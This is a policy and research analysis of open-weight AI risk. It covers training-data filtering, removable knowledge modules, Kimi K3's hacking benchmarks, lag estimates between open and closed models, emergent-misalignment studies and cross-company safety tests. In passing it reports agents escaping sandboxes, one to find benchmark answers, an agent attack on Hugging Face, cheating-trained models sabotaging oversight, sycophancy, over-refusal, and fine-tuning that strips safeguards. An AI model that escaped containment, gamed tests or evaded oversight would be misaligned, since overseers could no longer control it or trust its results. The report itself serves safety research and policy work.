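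A second safeguard was circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. It helped by making the models worse at using the supplied passages, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passages.

Filtering training data can remove specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it doesn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour that needs no such knowledge, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests.

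The results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered its training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still no worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way. This is probably because a model can still learn a subject from half the material. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged, but their models were small and weak even for their size, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a model as capable as gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues add that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

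Filtering training data is probably most useful for reducing the risk that a novice gets help with a biological weapon. It is less suited to preventing hacking, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to repair a security flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it. Even so, Moonshot has since tried removing cyberattack material from the training data of one of its Kimi models.

### Modules that a developer can remove

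Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer pays to train a second model on the full data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. The research comes mainly from AE Studio and Anthropic, and Dario Amodei called it promising in Anthropic's July statement on open weights.

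The method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of an ordinary model. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. Training on general text always updates the shared part, and sometimes a random module is switched on as well so that the shared part learns to work with and without the modules. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

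Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. Filtering would have required five models to offer the same choices, using five times the training compute.

A ratio of computing power measures how much of a subject the stripped model retains. Suppose an ordinary model takes 100 units of computing to finish its training. If it could predict virology text as well as the stripped model after only 60 units, the stripped model scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the stripped model has lost nothing, and lower scores mean more of the subject is gone. The score stays well above zero partly because general language skills help a model predict any text.

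The modules worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the training data labelled, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and modular ones scored 0.60. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. In a modular model, the virology module has already specialised, so it seems to absorb much of their content. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so this could be an advantage.

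The method has not yet been shown to work on a frontier model. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, against gpt-oss's 117 billion. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do, and they didn't study the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their fine-tuning attack was also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million word fragments instead of 300 million. They expect a determined attacker with more data could recover part of the missing knowledge.

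If the method does work on larger models, a company could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories. Anthropic can't do this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, because publishing Fable's weights would also give everyone Mythos's abilities. Even with modules, overlapping subjects would be difficult to separate. For example, a model without its cybersecurity module might also be worse at writing secure software.

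### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers would need to solve to manage the risks of open weights properly. They group the problems into five areas that address different risks.

| Area | Risk it could reduce | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | A model teaches novices dangerous science | Models may work out dangerous facts from harmless text |
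| Training that resists tampering | Attackers strip out safeguards cheaply | Most defences fail within a few hundred steps |
| Tests on altered models | A developer trusts misleading results and releases a dangerous model | Attackers can also merge, compress or edit models, and nobody can test every combination |
| Release in stages | Problems appear only after the weights are public | A developer may keep part of a model on its own servers, but users might reconstruct that part |
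| Tracing models | Harmful copies spread unnoticed | Attackers can remove many of the marks that identify a model |

Tracing can't prevent misuse, but it can help a repository such as Hugging Face find and remove altered models. This is needed to address some of the worst known harm from open weights, which tests of a text model's biology and hacking skills don't cover. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

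They also argue that developers need to be open about their research, methods and test results, not just their weights. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss. It published how it had tested the model, so that other developers could do the same, but kept the altered weights and the finer details of the training private. The study would be useful even to a company that never releases its models' weights, because those weights can be stolen.

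### A risk framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, turned much of this research into a procedure. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets out what a company should do before and after it publishes a highly capable model. Z.ai made GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

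They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on monitoring or on closing accounts. They say the developer needs to test the model under malicious fine-tuning before release. They also recommend comparing the model with what is already available, and testing it most thoroughly if it exceeds the best closed models.

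The results put a model in one of three zones. A company can publish the weights of a green model if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to vetted researchers first. The company should hold back a red model. If a published model later turns out to be red, the developer can't take it back, so Concordia AI and Z.ai can only suggest measures for others to take.

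The framework gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. In August 2026 the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This could reduce the risk of attacks in the first weeks, because defenders get time to look for flaws before everyone has the model. It does nothing about later misuse. The framework describes the order of the steps but doesn't give the results of the evaluations.

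The framework only partly addresses the problem that test results become outdated. Under it, developers should retest a model when they change its training data, design, tools or form of release, and should review their thresholds as open models become more capable. But a published model can also become more dangerous when someone else finds a better way to fine-tune it, and its developer may never find out.

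Companies would also apply the framework to their own models. It has no numerical cut-off for open weights and relies on an overall judgement that includes how well society could cope with an attack, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. Toh and Jain would instead have regulators or an independent body decide who may have a model, which would remove the conflict of interest. But their rule against publishing frontier weights would apply even to a model that had passed every test.

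Concordia AI and Z.ai leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that view, since the agents ran on a closed company's computers. But OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype afterwards only because nobody else had a copy.

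## Kimi K3: near-frontier weights that anyone can download

Keeping a model's weights private only delays public access to its abilities if another company soon publishes an equally capable model. Advocates of restriction say the delay is still worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good test of how long that delay lasts and what defenders can do in that time.

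### The July release

Moonshot began offering K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 2.7 trillion weights, which made it the largest open-weight language model at the time and about 23 times the size of the larger gpt-oss model. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up more than a terabyte of memory. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to rent computers or go through a hosting company, which could keep records of what they do.

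Moonshot was also short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own hardware, so Moonshot could compete with American developers without buying all the chips itself.

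The release alarmed Washington partly because the United States had been trying to slow Chinese AI by restricting sales of advanced chips. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said K3 narrowed the American lead and showed the limits of those restrictions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Officials also accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) notes that Chinese open-weight models were also gaining users abroad, which added to the concern.

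Most of this was about competition. The best early evidence on safety came from a test that two governments ran before the weights came out.

### What the British and American testers found

The UK AISI and the US government's centre for testing AI models, CAISI (2026), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before the weights were due for release.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks, with credit for each stage the model reaches. K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

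The testers also used the 32-step simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over, in April. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models.

These results can support quite different estimates of the delay. K3's average was close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 steps, and Anthropic had released that model five months earlier. But K3's one complete success came just over three months after Mythos Preview's first. A one-in-ten chance of success is useful to an attacker who can keep trying on badly defended targets, though each failure on a real network risks discovery.

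Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 more dependable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks. K3 kept track of what it had done and recovered better when an approach failed. When it searched for flaws, however, it did not demonstrate a real security impact.

K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attack work in the joint test. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. For someone without trusted access, the practical difference between K3 and an American model could be smaller than the scores suggest, because the stronger American model may refuse to help.

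Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online, a month after OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

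Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

One likely reason is that much of the improvement came from getting better at programming in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent. A model that can understand a large program, run it, and keep working until it fixes a fault already has much of what it needs to attack that program. The blog also describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training, so leaving hacking material out of that training would not erase what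 K3 had already learned. The researchers who filtered dangerous biology out of their models' data had trained those models from scratch, and dangerous biology is easier to separate from ordinary knowledge than hacking is.

The 81 percent is also the score of the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with a good collection of hacking exercises could train it further, and the uncut version's 90.5 percent gives a rough idea of how much ability they might recover.

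Moonshot's choice looks better in terms of marginal risk. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Releasing the uncut version would have raised the best open score by almost 5 points, while releasing the cut version did not raise it. But this standard only keeps Moonshot from going beyond its rivals. If DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 95 percent, Moonshot can publish one that scores 94 and still meet it. The standard is also voluntary, and a single developer that doesn't follow it can raise the limit for everyone else.

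### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the first closed model that scored as well on a test as a new open model. The time between the two releases is the open model's lag.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July before K3's weights came out, applied this method to hacking. It used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, as well as simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the main network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

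Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be shorter. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's September estimate was 4.4 months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report containing the estimate as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

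The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index designed for comparing models over several years. By this estimate, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public, and K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test makes a large difference even for the same model. The table compares AISI's results for two open models with their lags on a general index, which come from the chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*

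| Open model | General index | AISI's short hacking tasks | AISI's main simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

Both models did worst on the network, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack without help. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or had trouble sticking to a long plan.

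The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from hosted American models whose safeguards block such work, those outputs would have contained few good examples of it. But this is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private test results and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, intentionally or not. If the same were true of Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro's 64-day gap would become about four months. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through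 outside hosting companies, whose copies may not work as well as the developer's own.

Tests also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models from different years, because people design each test around what models of that time find hard. Once both open and closed models solve nearly all of a test, it can't show which is better.

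Even on a single index, the lag depends on when you measure it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its weights and score had not changed. The best open model falls another day behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. An average of lags on release days, when they are shortest, will therefore be shorter than the typical lag over the year.

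All of these estimates start from the closed model's release, but its developer had it earlier. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, so defenders with trusted access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview may get more time to prepare than his figures suggest.

A short lag doesn't necessarily mean a small difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found corresponded to an average of 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. AISI also cautions against using its estimate to predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

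The best-supported estimate for hacking is still four to seven months, because it comes from hacking tests. It may already be out of date, since AISI made the estimate before it could test K3 in the same way.

### What defenders can finish in five months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw from 1 January, and an open model can do the same from 1 June. A software company with access to the closed model searches its programs in the first days of January and finds 200 serious flaws. Its engineers repair ten a week and finish around 21 May. Customers then have about a week and a half to install the last updates before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws.

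With a 64-day lag, the company would have repaired only about 90 flaws when the open model came out, leaving 110 for attackers to look for. A second company without access to the closed model would have to start searching on the same day as the attackers, however long the lag.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported another 3,491 open-source flaws to maintainers between 22 May and 2 November, and learned of 532 more patches. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, with more than 2,100 patches in three weeks. Five months may be enough for a company with its own engineers, but volunteers can fall further behind in that time. A hospital that runs an old booking system may never get a patch if the maker has gone out of business.

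Once open-weight models catch up, attacks also become cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. Defenders can use the cheaper models too. Moonshot argues that open weights would let more organisations check older software that gets little attention. This is probably true, but the checks are most useful to organisations that also have someone to fix the flaws they find.

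Defenders could do much less in five months against a new pathogen. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December, after an exceptionally fast and expensive effort. Billions of people still needed doses at that point. Vaccine developers in 2020 also knew which virus they were fighting, which defenders would not know if all they had learned was that a closed model could help an amateur make a pandemic virus.

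Some precautions could be in place within five months. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully, and governments could buy masks. Fewer people could also make the attempt during the delay. But for biology, defenders would need years to build a real remedy, and nothing about the recent lags suggests that keeping American weights private can give them that long.

The lag may also differ in biology. AISI says its results apply only to hacking, and the general indexes don't measure whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. A separate CAISI assessment found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

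### Would others publish anyway?

Thorbecke writes in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that after K3's release, reports spread that the US government was considering a crackdown on Chinese models themselves, as well as on the companies behind them. A rule against using Chinese weights might protect companies from hidden flaws in the models, but it would do little to keep attackers from using them. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have lost the model it used to investigate the July attack, while a criminal could have kept a copy.

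The US government could also stop American companies from publishing powerful weights. Judging by Raschka's figures, doing so in late 2026 would probably have made little difference to what the public could get. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, was already available. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, attackers would have lost nothing important if it had been withheld, but American organisations that need to run a model themselves and don't want a Chinese one would have lost an option.

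K3's release is the best case for the argument that others will publish anyway, but that argument doesn't apply to an American company that is ahead of every open model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, no Chinese developer had equivalent weights to publish, and in July K3 still could not complete any of the 41 Chrome attacks that the best closed models often could. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights, attackers would have had them at once. An American rule against publishing weights could therefore delay attackers by months or not at all, depending on how the model compares with what people can already download.

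Some writers think even those months no longer matter much. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has called for better cyber defences. An article in Lawfare interprets this as a sign that the allies no longer believe they can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users. Aspen Digital cites a remark by XBOW, a company that makes automated hacking tests, that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if Z.ai had released it half a year earlier. Both are good reasons for organisations to strengthen their defences now. But AISI also measured a preparation time of about half a year, which is long enough for companies with their own engineers to make many repairs.

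### Chips, distillation and testing

Supporters of restriction have three main replies to the objection that Chinese developers will publish whatever the United States does.

Supporters of chip controls want to use them to lengthen the lag. K3 is mixed evidence that this works. Moonshot built a near-frontier model despite the controls, but if the White House is right that it used banned chips, part of the problem is enforcement. Moonshot also suspended new subscriptions, which shows that it had less computing power than it wanted. That shortage may also have made publishing the weights more attractive, because other companies could then run K3 for users on their own chips. If so, chip controls could delay Chinese models and still give their developers a reason to release the weights.

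Action against distillation could also slow Chinese developers if they depend on it as heavily as American officials believe, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it contributed to K3. The Decoder suggests that K3 got little of its skill at exploits from American models. If so, stopping distillation might slow gains in hacking ability less than gains in general ability.

Amodei's proposal for international testing goes further, because it would apply to dangerous models wherever their developers were based. The British and American assessment of K3 shows that foreign governments can test a Chinese model before its weights are released, if the developer first offers it as an online service. But neither government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. If K3 had matched Mythos Preview, the testers could have given defenders four days' warning.

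Only the Chinese government has direct power over Chinese developers, and it has begun to worry about some of the same abilities. In mid-October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems. It was still open for public comment a week later, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

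The proposal could reduce releases of capable open models more than any American rule, since Chinese companies publish the best ones. Its effect depends largely on whether officials would treat publishing a model's weights as an export, and whether a general model that is good at hacking would count as a restricted tool. If K3.1 Pro would count, Moonshot's 9.5-point cut is unlikely to be enough. If only specialised hacking programs count, Chinese companies could keep publishing general models with much the same abilities.

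## Emergent misalignment and the cross-company tests: what safety research needs

The companies behind the July 2026 open letter also argued that open weights advance safety research. Kimi K3 and its successors give researchers capable models to study, but supporting the argument requires examples of discoveries that nobody could have made through a developer's service. Two projects from 2025 help test the argument. In one, outsiders found that narrow training could make a model malicious in general, and other researchers then looked inside models to find out why. In the other, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without releasing any weights.

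### How insecure code made a model malicious

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was unsafe. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did this about 20 percent of the time on one selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

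The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have learned something from harming a user who didn't expect it.

Betley's team found the same effect in open-weight models, including a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights, though it was weaker there. In June 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced it in much smaller open models, the smallest with half a billion weights, by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These models gave malicious answers up to 40 percent of the time, and 99 percent of their answers were coherent. This made them easier to study than the Qwen programming model, whose answers were often confused. Turner's team published the models so others could examine them.

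Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment without needing open weights. They used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers, which accepts training examples and returns access to an altered model. But customers can see only what the model writes, so the team could not use the service to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o.

### Looking inside GPT-4o

OpenAI could examine its own model's internals. Its paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), began by showing that the effect was not limited to code. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also made it broadly malicious. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused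 slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

OpenAI's researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. Each layer of a model turns every word fragment into a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers into components called features. Each feature responds to a particular kind of text, which people can often identify by reading the passages that activate it most.

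The autoencoder found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. The researchers ran the original and altered models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose from the original to the altered model. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features to test whether it caused bad behaviour or merely accompanied it. Steering replaces *h*, the list of numbers for a word fragment, with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction that represents the feature. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

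Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful represented what OpenAI called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the altered models behave better. This supports the idea that GPT-4o had already learned to represent malicious characters during its original training, and that training on bad advice made it act more like one. After OpenAI rewarded versions of its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, they sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

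The study also found that further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Developers could also monitor the toxic persona feature during training, since it could sometimes reveal a problem before the test questions did.

OpenAI partly blames the July 2026 attack on training that had rewarded agents for cheating. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice. Their result is a reason to examine how the prototype's training shaped its behaviour, which METR was not allowed to do.

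### What outsiders did with open weights

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a University of Bonn team (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same method to four open-weight models. They found that bad training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people use in jailbreaks. By steering single features, they could make normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal.

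To find out where these features came from, the team also searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for passages that activated the features. They kept finding stories about villains and domination. OpenAI had the data to do something similar with GPT-4o, but outsiders did not. This step required open text to search as well as downloadable weights.

The Bonn team also found that bad training weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar change in the company's own models, and reports that restoring some of the weakened features corrected the models' behavior.

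*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined why a model altered by bad training answers some questions much worse than others. It found that the model's internal activity before that training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. A customer of a closed service couldn't make that prediction, because the service doesn't reveal internal activity.

The table sets out the least access that each step of this research required.

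| Step | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Make GPT-4o malicious and question it | OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service |
| Produce the effect in a very small model and share the altered copies | Downloadable weights |
| Find and steer the features responsible in some model | Downloadable weights |
| Find and steer them in GPT-4o | Access to GPT-4o's internals |
| Repeat the experiment on a GPT-4o that never had safety training | A version that OpenAI keeps private |
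| Trace the features to kinds of training text | Weights and a large collection of similar text |

OpenAI could let outsiders carry out the steps that require access to GPT-4o's internals without releasing the model publicly. It has promised such access to some of the evaluators now working inside the company. Some safety research requires more than access to a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had to train their models from scratch to test filtered training data.

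Emergent misalignment is good evidence that open weights help safety research, but not that safety research requires them. Outsiders discovered the effect through OpenAI's closed service, and OpenAI was among the first to explain it. Open weights let many other people check and extend that explanation without asking OpenAI, using models far less capable than the leading ones.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

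In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each used the other's public API, without access to the weights, and each switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by having a Claude model invent difficult situations and play the other parts in long conversations. It found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall.

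GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. In simulations they gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and developing spyware, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, models began by questioning a simulated user's delusions and ended up encouraging them. o3 instead refused too much, clearly inappropriately in about 4 percent of these extreme conversations.

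In its half of the cross-company tests, OpenAI (2025) evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to tempt models into inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more. In one test, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and revealed the password after explaining that it would not.

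Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6 percent of conversations. The software couldn't run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI did not expose. With a downloaded reasoning model, testers can read everything it writes before its final answer.

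Some of the results were out of date by the time they appeared, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had a newer Opus model. If the companies had published the weights of the older models, anyone could still repeat the tests.

The exercise shows that much safety testing needs neither weights nor special access. An ordinary customer could have run most of it, except the tests the filters would have blocked. Each company mainly contributed its own private tests, which covered situations the other had not thought to try. OpenAI gives whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as examples. It said Anthropic's findings on most other subjects matched what it was already working on, so the exercise mostly confirmed known problems.

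The exercise also covered only models that the public could already use. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face a year later was an internal model, so another exercise on the same terms would not have included it.

It's unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise, and neither report commits its company to a second round. OpenAI wrote that common testing software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much work to arrange. They thought companies could reach more people by publishing their tests, and Anthropic had released several of its own. Publishing tests is another kind of openness that doesn't involve publishing a model, but it also lets developers train their models to pass those tests.

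### Do findings on open models apply to the frontier?

Much safety research uses models weaker than the ones that cause the most concern. For emergent misalignment, results from weaker models were similar to those from stronger ones. The effect appeared in small open models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and researchers found similar features behind it in open and closed models. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single experiment because the models had different developers and training data.

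But some results differed even between experiments at one company. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers, a version without safety training became about as malicious as the normal one. When it used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially worse than the normal one. A researcher who had studied only the first method might have concluded that safety training makes no difference. The joint tests also found differences between models from one company, as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when asked to help with violence.

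Some problems may also appear only in very capable models. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) and more than 100 contributors, calls for better tests of models that can tell when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do. A weak model that can't recognise a test is little use for studying this. The July attack depended on about 1,200 agents working together for days, which an experiment on a model with half a billion weights could not have predicted.

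*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying how they work, because outsiders lack the information to rule out other explanations for a result. It adds that higher reported scores alone are not a good reason to use a closed model instead of an open one.

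This argument is strong when researchers want to know how language models work in general, but weaker when they want to know whether a particular product is safe. Millions of people were using GPT-4o through ChatGPT, and Anthropic could not have learned from experiments on Qwen that GPT-4o would help plan an attack. Testing GPT-4o itself, even imperfectly, was better for this purpose than carefully testing another model.

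The shrinking gap between open and closed models lets outside researchers study the inner workings of more capable models. The best open models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4o, the model in which Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment. But many university groups don't have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they often study much smaller ones. And even with a lag of only two months, outsiders who have only open weights cannot warn anyone about a new kind of behaviour before a frontier model shows it.

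### How much research uses open weights

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) tallies which models researchers use in papers about language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using an open-weight family rose steadily to 44 percent in 2026. OpenAI's GPT models were still the most common choice.

After adjustment for other differences, about 52 percent of papers with a Chinese affiliation used an open-weight model, compared with about 28 percent of papers with no visible link to China. A third of the open-weight use in the second group involved Chinese models. If the US government banned Chinese models, American researchers would lose some of the models they use, but they could turn to others.

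The count covers all language-model research, and safety research could rely on open weights more or less than the average. Researchers who study models' internals almost have to use open weights, unless they work for a developer. Using open weights also doesn't mean a study needed them. Someone may download a model because it is cheap, even though they could have run the same experiment through a closed service.

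A count of papers also doesn't show how ideas move between open and closed development. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, notes that closed developers often adopt safety techniques first developed on open models, and that work on closed models also informs open research. The Bonn team, for example, could reuse OpenAI's method for studying GPT-4o without having the model's weights.

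### Shared safety tools

Companies can also publish models meant to make other systems safer. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a policy the user writes. For instance, a forum for teenagers and a site for cancer patients could give it different rules about discussing drugs. By mid-December people were downloading it more than 40,000 times a month, according to ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* (2025). ROOST builds open tools for online safety, and Hugging Face was one of its founding members.

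On 8 December ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco, where 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits tried out the model. Some compared versions of a policy, while others built the model into their existing systems or tried to trick it with escalating requests. OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its paid services. The hackathon was the kind of open, collaborative safety work that Delangue later called for, and it took place seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

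*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that such tools matter because safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself. Nvidia later made the same argument about safety. For example, the operator of a small website cannot retrain GPT-4o but can check its output before anyone sees it.

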